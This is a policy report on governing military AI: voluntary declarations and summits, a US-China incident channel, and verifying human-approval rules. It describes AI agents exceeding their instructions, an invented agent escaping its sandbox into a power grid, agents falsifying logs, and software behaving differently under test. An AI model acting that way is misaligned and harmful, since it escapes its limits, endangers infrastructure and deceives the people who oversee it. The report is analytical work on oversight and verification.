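The United States presented its political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it accept ten measures, including reviewing the legality of military AI, putting senior officials in charge of the uses with the gravest consequences, training operators, testing systems throughout their life, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

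The declaration covers much more than the expert group's text, including software that is not a weapon, such as the program that labelled a lorry as a launcher. But it prohibits nothing and does not provide for anyone to check what endorsing states do. The February version contained a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, which the United States removed before November.

A series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began, ran alongside the declaration:

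| Summit | Document | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 states at the close and 45 on Spain's later list, without the United States or China |

In The Hague, governments agreed mostly on the importance of the subject. The Seoul document was more specific and included the wording on human control of nuclear decisions that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used in 2022. In A Coruña, the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They also agreed to share information about their national oversight, as far as security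 allows.

Delegates at A Coruña gave several reasons for the fall in support. Relations between the United States and its European allies were tense, and some governments hesitated to sign joint documents before they knew how those relations would develop. The text was also closer to actual policy than its predecessors, which made it harder to sign without consulting the defence ministry. Governments also feared restricting themselves while Russia and China moved ahead.

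Ten signatures came later, which suggests that some of the shortfall was only delay. But 45 is still well below 63, and the loss of the United States matters more than the total. The United States had led the work on voluntary principles and presented them as the realistic alternative to a treaty. By 2026 it was rejecting the treaty and had not signed the newest voluntary principles either.

### Military AI at the General Assembly

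The same change appears in the General Assembly's votes on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly treats separately from autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on the subject by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The United States voted in favour, but voted against a second resolution in 2025.

The United States changed its vote after a new administration took office, and it also changed its vote on the resolution on autonomous weapons. A particular phrase in either text is therefore unlikely to explain the change, and a state that wants the American vote back may gain little from redrafting.

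States held informal exchanges on military AI at the UN from 15 to 17 June 2026. Governments can compare positions in such exchanges but cannot adopt rules. The exchanges are useful because they cover targeting software and forecasts for cabinets, which fall outside the expert group's work. The General Assembly could turn them into a formal process by majority vote. But if the armies that use targeting software most did not take part, the participants would have trouble finding out how it works.

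### Whether only a treaty will work

Campaigners go further, arguing from this record that voluntary commitments fail when they become burdensome, that a treaty would restrain the states that matter, that states can write rules clear enough to follow, and that there is no time for anything weaker.

The first of these claims has good support. The United States revoked its presidential order on AI and left the consensus on military AI within about a year. But governments also leave treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the ban on anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. A treaty does make leaving slower and more public, which gives neighbours time to respond.

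The second claim is harder to defend. Russia, the United States and Israel could refuse to join. Stop Killer Robots accepts this and says that states which still value international law should go ahead anyway. A treaty might influence outsiders indirectly, for instance if a member's factories stopped supplying parts for prohibited weapons or its army refused to use them in joint operations. The size of this effect would depend on which states join, and it would be small if no major arms producer did.

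States have agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon but not on which weapons they must give up. A treaty would require them to decide. That is a reason to negotiate one, but it also means the negotiations will probably be long.

Urgency is a reason to start on both a treaty and voluntary principles, but it does not favour the treaty, which is slower. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely. According to activists cited by CNA, drones able to strike independently have so far appeared in only a few conflicts, so states may still have time to act before that happens. But a treaty takes years to negotiate and must then be ratified, whereas an army can adopt a testing standard this year.

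Whether a treaty or voluntary principles work better depends on whether a state would gain by breaking the rule. An army has its own reasons to test software and train officers, since weapons that hit the wrong targets waste ammunition and can kill its own soldiers. Voluntary principles can help here by spreading good methods. But an army that is losing a war might gain a great deal by breaking a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people, so that ban needs the legal force of a treaty and probably some way to detect violations.

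The version that delegates discussed late on the last night in Geneva, which had binding and non-binding elements, would have allowed this division. The expert group could still propose it in 2028, with a short protocol for the prohibitions and a separate set of recommended practices for testing and training. The convention could adopt the protocol only if Russia accepted it, but other states could take up the recommended practices without waiting.

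## Confidence-building and incident warnings between rivals

Neither China nor the United States signed the latest voluntary principles on military AI, and both are racing to build better systems. They still share an interest in not going to war over a software fault. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman said that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts depend on mutual interest rather than trust. Confidence-building measures are designed for rivals in this position.

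### What a warning changes

An army that sees 20,000 foreign troops moving towards its border may not be able to tell an exercise from an invasion. The movement is less alarming if the neighbour announced the exercise six weeks earlier, named the units and said when they would go home. The announcement leaves the neighbour's forces unchanged and affects only how its rival interprets the movement.

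Arms control limits weapons or conduct, so each party worries that the other will gain by cheating. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the September 2026 arrangement between China and the United States limits neither and has no verification or enforcement. But a government has its own reason to warn its rival of an incident, because it does not want to face retaliation for something it never ordered.

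AI could make ambiguous events more common. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack and may treat system failures as hostile acts.

Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, inside an important network. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival sent the agent deliberately. How far a warning should change that estimate depends on how often the rival would send one after an accident, and how often it would send one as a cover story for an attack. The figures here are invented:

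| When the rival sends a warning | Chance of a deliberate attack if a warning arrives | Chance if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Never, because there is no channel | Does not apply | 30% |
| After 90% of accidents and 20% of attacks | 9% | 77% |
| After 45% of accidents and 20% of attacks | 16% | 38% |
| After 90% of accidents and 90% of attacks | 30% | 30% |

The 9% is the chance of an attack with a warning (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06) divided by the chance of any warning (0.06 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69).

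A reliable channel also makes silence suspicious. If warnings follow nearly all accidents, a missing warning raises the estimated probability of an attack from 30% to 77%. That helps if the rival is attacking, but it is dangerous if the rival's officials haven't heard about the accident yet.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it did not continue after the US administration changed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start another one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where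 American officials proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. At the September summit, the leaders agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

The two governments described the result differently. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and its spokesman kept calling the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. If the Americans later argued that "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models, ordinary targeting software would fall outside the talks.

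China's account of the summit also included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control" and a promise to work together to prevent misuse. The passages that War on the Rocks quotes from the American account cover only the dialogue, the date of its next meeting and the channel. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* notes that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump opposes global regulation.

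The US and Chinese governments both confirmed their communication channel for AI incidents, but the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would count or what information the countries would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, covers a speech in which Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were still establishing the channel.

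The governments had promised a further exchange by November, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it took place. The broadcaster VOA had expected it around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said they had discussed AI. Press coverage of the summit describes no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

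The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

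A rule that a person must be involved in every military decision might prohibit a ship's automatic missile defences. A rule covering only major actions would allow them, and perhaps also thousands of small strikes that software selects one at a time. Neither rule defines "involved", so a hurried approval might be enough to comply.

No written statement includes the understanding, VOA reports, though Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration on the same trip reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" but gave no details. A spoken understanding may restrain the two leaders while both are in office,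 but an officer in either army cannot look up what it requires, and a later president could dispute what the two men agreed to.

### What an incident channel needs

A government cannot warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. Even honest companies would miss some incidents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese cyber campaign in 2025 because the attackers were using its platform, where its staff look for abuse. CNAS expects most AI-enabled attacks to be much less visible. If companies detected and reported only half as many accidents, the 9% in the table would become 16%.

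The governments would also need a threshold for sending a notice. Triolo suggests sending one when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI crisis into four stages: initiation, action, effect and response. Triolo's threshold would produce a notice during the action stage, when there may still be time to prevent harm, but duty officers might receive so many notices that they stopped reading them carefully. Chan's would produce fewer notices, but most would arrive after harm such as a hospital shutdown had already occurred. A sensible compromise would require immediate notice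 of any unauthorised access to a short list of networks, such as power grids, hospitals and nuclear command, and notice of other incidents only if they caused serious harm.

The channel should carry questions as well as incident notices. War on the Rocks cites a claim that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries in spring 2026. In such a case, the country accused of planning something has no incident to report, so its rival has to ask whether the intelligence is true.

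The channel needs someone at each end who can understand the answers, because a diplomat who has to find an engineer to read a server log could lose hours during an incident. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 Geneva meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

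China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms-control department. The United States divides the subject among several agencies, and the Treasury Secretary leads on relations with China. A permanent American office with its own engineers could respond to incident warnings at any hour and might continue under later presidents.

Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A notice could reveal a software flaw that the sender's own spies use, and a reply could reveal how the victim detected the agent. Fixed forms would reduce this risk. They could have fields for when the incident began, which addresses and accounts the agent uses, which systems it has reached and how to stop it, but no field for code.

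Plain text would also be easier to trust than software, given the state of relations. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, says that a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American technicians would probably be just as reluctant to run a repair program from China.

Few incidents need a president's attention. Melanie Sisson, who developed the four-phase model, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. Duty officers would need advance permission to send the facts about any other incident, and to give the first notice even of those that go to leaders.

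### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, have also proposed limits on what each country's AI may do to the other's networks. They published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the Washington summit. Both participate in the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the ideas, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

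Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous agent could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell the resulting attack from one its rival had ordered. Her rule would still allow humans to order such attacks.

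Jiang proposes two red lines for nuclear systems: AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and it must never autonomously attack nuclear command systems. The first extends the pledge that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

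Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, proposed a stricter rule in his response to Sisson's earlier paper. Each country would pledge never to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. This would be easier to apply, because a country that found a rival's AI in its nuclear network would not need to determine whether a human had ordered the intrusion before calling it a violation or an accident. The rule would also be compatible with the view of Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, because each country could keep AI in its own warning systems.

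Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Suppose an officer approves an agent's mission to map a rival's power grid, and the agent finds a way to switch off a substation and does so. The officer's government might say that a human controlled the operation because a human approved it, while the rival might answer that nobody approved the blackout. A shared definition could require a person to name the network in advance and give separate approval for any action that disrupts it.

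The two expert teams have not yet agreed on common definitions. They keep separate American and Chinese glossaries so that each side knows what the other means, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that experts need more research on actual military uses to define human control in practice. Working through cases like the substation might therefore achieve more than further debate over which adjective should describe human control.

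### An agent in the power grid

In this invented case, a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that looks for weak points in computer networks. The agent is meant to stay inside a practice network, but a configuration error lets it reach the internet, where it breaks into an American power company's network. The Chinese and American navies are in a stand-off in the South China Sea that week. The US government has previously accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure, so its officials have reason to suspect a deliberate attack by the Chinese state.

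| Hour | Without a channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the power company's network with a stolen password. | The same happens. |
| 2 | The Chinese engineers notice strange traffic. They shut down most copies of the agent and tell nobody. | The engineers shut down most copies and report the accident to their regulator, as Chinese law in this example requires. |
| 3 | American security staff find the agent near a substation's controls and trace it to China. | The Americans find it too, and ask China about it through the channel. |
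| 4 | US officials conclude that China is probably preparing an attack. | Chinese duty officers reply that it was an accident. They list the agent's addresses and accounts and explain how to stop the remaining copies. |
| 6 | One remaining copy switches off the substation, and 200,000 homes lose power. | American technicians block the listed accounts, and the activity stops. |
| 8 | The president orders a cyberattack on the Chinese servers. | The technicians search for anything the notice left out, while officials brief both leaders. |
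| 12 | Chinese commanders, who know nothing about the accident, see an unprovoked American attack and prepare to respond. | The power is still on. The United States demands a full report and keeps watching the network. |

The channel helps mainly because the reply in hour 4 includes a claim the Americans can test. If they block the listed accounts and the agent keeps operating from others, they have grounds to doubt the Chinese explanation. Without the channel, the Chinese government is as badly informed as the American one. A domestic reporting law alone would have helped a little, because Beijing would at least have understood why the Americans struck.

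The case assumes that the engineers notice the problem within two hours. If they took ten hours, Chinese officials could only reply that they were investigating, and the substation might fail anyway. The reply could still delay retaliation, especially if it included a time for the next update.

An honest notice might also be wrong, because a company may not know everything its agent did. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to falsify logs. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that a large AI-enabled attack could also disrupt digital communications, so the channel should have a backup that does not depend on ordinary networks.

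If the agent belonged to the Chinese army, duty officers would probably be much less free to explain it. The September announcements do not specify whether the channel covers military systems, a serious gap that Jiang's military hotline would fill.

### Silence, deception and delay

China has often left American calls unanswered. In 1999, after the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese leader Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to another War on the Rocks article. In February 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says Chinese officials do not want to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

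The usual reply is that a notice is easier than a conversation. If the United States sends China the facts about an American accident, the message is useful even if nobody in Beijing answers. This argument is much weaker when the accident is Chinese, as in the power-grid case. Freeman says that the Chinese system discourages junior officers from taking the initiative, so the first notice might wait for a political decision. To prevent that delay, leaders would need to authorise a limited factual notice in advance, and both sides should practise sending it every month.

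A country could also send a false notice to cover an attack. If attackers sent notices as often as the victims of accidents did, a notice would leave the estimate at 30% (last row of the earlier table). Notices are more credible if they contain information that would make a real attack fail. For example, a government that wanted to keep its agent in the grid would lose that access if it listed all the agent's accounts. Sun proposes adding technical checks to crisis channels to distinguish real failures from hostile acts, and Kahl suggests ways to verify text and voices, because someone could use AI to imitate an official.

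A determined attacker could still reveal one agent and hide another, so the recipient should keep its defences up and search the whole network regardless of the notice's contents. The notice is a reason to delay retaliation while technicians check. In most cases, a few hours' delay would harm a large power less than attacking over an accident.

The third objection is that governments may talk to avoid accepting limits. War on the Rocks acknowledges that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Events in 2026 give this worry some support, since three meetings between Trump and Xi produced a dialogue, an unfinished channel and an unwritten understanding. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

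If McGuire is right, the talks have not replaced a stronger agreement, because none was available. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in new ones. The talks could help prepare for limits, because governments could learn from a record of real incidents which systems fail and how. But governments could also point to the talks when asked to do more. A public deadline would make that harder. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least announce when the channel will open, which incidents it covers and who will answer it.

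## How compliance could be checked

When Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in AI's military decisions, they announced no way for either country to tell whether the other complies. Verification means collecting and checking evidence of compliance. It is easiest when an agreement limits numbers. If two countries each promise to keep no more than 500 missile silos, each can count the other's by satellite.

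A rule that a person must approve every strike is much harder to check because it limits how an army uses its weapons. A software update can remove the approval step without changing anything visible on a drone. The army might also install software with two modes, one that requires approval and one that doesn't, and plan to switch to the second only when a war begins.

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a neutron detector that distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They find no comparable test for AI, because researchers cannot yet explain how a neural network works in terms that all experts would accept. This limitation matters less for a rule requiring human approval, because the step that waits for approval can be ordinary code outside the neural network, which an engineer can read.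 It is harder to show that every drone was running that code when it fired.

### Why inspection can help an enemy

Inspectors could learn more if they had more access, but the inspected country's adversaries could also learn more about its military. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

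In one model, one state could secretly build weapons while another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it learned to attack or arm. For example, inspectors might need to be able to catch 60% of violations to deter cheating, while any access that catches more than 40% would also show them how to destroy the bases they visit. No level of access would then work, even if both states preferred the deal to an arms race.

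In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether they were complying. However tempting it was to cheat, they could agree to as much inspection as they needed. Distrust prevents an agreement only when proving compliance also exposes secrets. Iraq, for instance, obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, because its leaders expected the United States to use the access to overthrow them.

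Inspecting military software could expose a lot of sensitive information. Inspectors might ask for a copy of a drone's code to confirm that the drone waits for approval. The copy could also show them how the drone recognises tanks, which disguises would fool it and how it copes with jamming. They would need access to every base and software laboratory to confirm that no other version of the code existed.

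*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing such secrets. One possibility is a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The inspected army would load its software, the inspectors would load their test, and the computer would output only "pass" or "fail". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is also cautiously optimistic about verification, but it doubts that industry will develop tools secure enough for arms control. War on the Rocks warns that solving one verification problem can worsen another. For example, better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also infer secrets from the same data.

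### Which technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely at technology that is hard to distinguish, and they see more unrelated secrets if it is in use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

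| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements possible, with little or no inspection |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements possible, with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of many uses and low distinguishability a "dead zone". Modern biotechnology and satellites are also in it. The only agreement they found in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems.

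Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, but this is a forecast, because their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. The forecast fits decision-support software well. The same program could search phone records for fraud or for people to bomb, and the only difference might be the data it receives.

The forecast fits some weapons less well. A ship's missile-defence gun has no civilian equivalent and does one job. Governments can also make a technology's different uses easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but a decade later the missiles were in silos and American analysts could easily distinguish them from space rockets. Armies could similarly put the approval step in a separate, sealed unit wired into each drone's firing circuit. Inspectors could then check the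 unit and its seal without reading the targeting software.

Requiring human approval also raises a problem that the two properties do not capture, because an inspector has to distinguish two military uses of the same drone, one with approval and one without. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing such problems should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, since others can observe the effects of behaviour. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

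### When cheating does not pay

Checks do not have to be perfect to deter cheating. A state has no reason to cheat if

gain from cheating < chance of detection × penalty if detected.

Suppose an army would gain 10 units of military advantage by letting its drones fire without approval. If its rival found out, the rival would do the same and other countries would stop selling the army parts, so the army would lose 40 units in total. The chance of detection must then be above 25% (10 ÷ 40) to deter the army. If only 10% of violations were detected, the loss would have to be above 100 units.

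This assumes that the penalty always follows detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If the rival responded to only half of the violations it detected, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50%. If it responded to one in five, the expected penalty would be at most 8 units, so even certain detection would not deter the army.

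Coe and Vaynman's model uses a fuller version of this condition, in which a cheating state can lose the benefits of the deal in two ways. Monitors may detect the secret effort, or the effort may succeed, at which point the model assumes that everyone knows about it. If the effort has a 20% chance of succeeding and monitors catch 30% of the efforts that have not succeeded, the total chance of losing the benefits is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. Assuming that everyone would know of a success is reasonable for a new missile force, but a drone fleet that has stopped waiting for approval may look the same, even in battle, as one that still waits. The chance of losing the benefits would then be only the monitors' 30%, and a penalty of 40 units would deter gains of up to 12 units instead of 17.6.

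When a violation is detected matters as well as how likely detection is. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. Verification would fail this test against a hidden wartime setting, because an army could switch its whole fleet within an hour and its rival would find out from the first strikes, if at all. Checks on past strikes can deter routine violations, but each side would still need defences against a sudden switch.

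### How many strikes to check

Inspectors would not need to examine every strike. If a share p of all strikes broke the rule and inspectors picked n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one strike complied, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n did. The table shows the results for different samples:

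| Share of strikes that broke the rule | 20 strikes checked | 60 strikes checked | 300 strikes checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

The total number of strikes hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. In the earlier example, the army had to face a chance of detection above 25%. If 5% of its strikes lacked approval, inspectors could reach that chance by checking six strikes. If the rival responded to only half of the violations it found, they would have to check 14.

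These numbers are this small only if inspectors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognised only half, checking 60 strikes would give them a 78% chance of finding a violation instead of 95%.

The formula also works only if the sample is drawn from all strikes. If the army kept unapproved strikes out of its records, inspectors could check 3,000 entries and find nothing. Making sure the records are complete may therefore matter more than reading many of them.

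### Six layers for large-scale AI

Completeness is easier to check for the largest AI systems, because developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because the most advanced AI requires it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how this could work. Their RAND working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The verifier would have to establish four things:

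1. Developers used their chips as they declared.
2. The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre or a scattered equivalent.

A cheating state would choose whichever of these it could fake most easily, so perfect checks inside known data centres would achieve little if the state could hide another one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

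| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Existing features are probably hackable |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the data the chips exchange match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the chips did more work than the developer declared | The analysis is unfinished and imprecise |
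| Whistleblower programmes | Staff reports of false declarations or hidden projects | A cheating state might involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and hidden sites | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers based on people are ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. They rely on secrets being harder to keep when many people know them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know enough to report a violation.

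The sensors could work with existing chips, but the method as a whole is untested. Verifiers would first rerun random parts of the declared training on computers they trusted, to see whether the results matched. They would then compare the declared work with the electricity used. If the declared work explained only 60% of the electricity, the developer would have to account for the rest.

Chip features and the strongest network taps are probably years away from being reliable enough to check compliance, although parts of the technology exist. The UK AI Security Institute has already used secure chip features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But a graduate student broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, according to Baker and colleagues, and a government would have far greater resources. Fixing a hardware flaw might mean replacing the chips,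 and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but the layers may be less independent when a government is cheating. It could use the same security service to pressure the staff, control the buildings where the sensors are and arrest a whistleblower.

### What carries over to military systems

This scheme works much better for [proposed limits on training frontier AI] than for most military uses. Baker and colleagues list restrictions on models specialised for military purposes among the rules the scheme could support, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. A drone's targeting software might run on a single small chip. Power meters in data centres could not detect it, and the team that wrote it might be too small for whistleblowers to be a reliable check.

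An army could give intelligence files to a general-purpose model that had passed every check during training and ask it to identify targets. The training records would not show this use.

The scheme might still help if a headquarters relied on a very large model. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features or network taps could keep the model encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips, so verifiers would know about every use. But an army would have to accept a rival's monitoring in some of its most secret data centres, where the trade-off between transparency and security is most severe.

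The scheme's tamper-evident seals, digitally signed records, random inspections and protected channels for whistleblowers could help check compliance with a rule about human approval, even if no one counted chips.

### Evidence about individual military decisions

Proposals for checking autonomous weapons are older than the UN talks on them. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (May 2013), Gubrud and Altmann argued that the checks an agreement needs depend partly on the weapons' military importance and on how hard it is to tell prohibited systems from permitted ones. About 40 countries have armed drones. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled the attacks carried out by armed uncrewed vehicles.

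An army could keep sealed decision logs, which would record what the operator saw, what the operator decided and when for each strike. A computer would turn each record into a short code called a hash, and altering even one word of the record would produce a different hash. The army would keep the record but send the hash to an international body straight away. If investigators later asked about a strike, the army would give them the record, and they would check that it produced the same hash.

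A matching hash proves that nobody rewrote the record after the strike, but the record might have been false from the start. Software could enter approvals in an operator's name, or the army could leave out a strike. Investigators could make omissions riskier by choosing craters, wreckage or reported deaths at random and asking for the corresponding records. The army might reveal only who approved the strike, when, and how long they spent on the decision, to keep its sensors and tactics secret.

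Two armies could show each other how they test autonomous weapons. Each would learn what the other checks for and might notice a gap, such as no test under jamming. But an army could share a careful procedure and not follow it, or test one version of the software and use another. Inspectors could detect a software substitution by comparing the hash of the tested software with the hash of the software on a few randomly chosen weapons.

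*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes research on American nuclear-safety cooperation with Russia and China. The research found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Armies could therefore begin by sharing general testing procedures, which are less sensitive than test results, because a list of failed tests would show an enemy how to defeat a weapon.

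An army could try to demonstrate compliance by letting foreign observers watch a drone find a target, wait, and fly home when nobody approves the strike. This would show that the drone can wait for approval, but it would be weak evidence about the rest of the fleet. Software can also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's did during emissions tests on its diesel cars. Observers could make cheating harder by choosing the drone and the test conditions at short notice.

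**Investigation after an incident.** Investigators could use wreckage, recovered memory chips, radio recordings and witnesses to establish what one weapon did and perhaps whether anyone approved it. But the army that used it could wipe the memory, refuse access or blame a jammed signal, and investigators might not reach a battlefield for months. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An agreement could treat a missing log the same way, but this would sometimes punish an army whose equipment had failed. Any penalty should come only after a request for clarification and a focused investigation, which Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings.

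**Whistleblowers**, such as soldiers and engineers, could reveal things that no log contains, such as an order to approve every target. They could also be mistaken or have a grudge, so investigators would need other evidence. An army could defeat this check by telling very few people about a violation, watching them closely and prosecuting anyone who talked.

The number of people who have to know about a violation depends on what it is. If drone crews stopped approving strikes, thousands of people might notice, whereas perhaps ten engineers would know about a hidden wartime setting. Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reports, rewards and regular meetings between staff and verifiers, all limited to an agreed subject. Army staff would need legal permission to tell foreigners certain secrets, which few governments would grant easily.

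The checks are stronger together. An army that wanted to fake approvals would have to create a false record before anyone asked for it, make it match the damage on the ground, and keep the crews quiet. Each is possible, but doing all three for hundreds of strikes would be difficult.

### Whether unverified rules are worth having

Sceptics argue that a rival will not give up a capability it considers critical just because it has signed an agreement. On that view, an agreement that nobody can verify is worse than none, because it restrains only honest governments.

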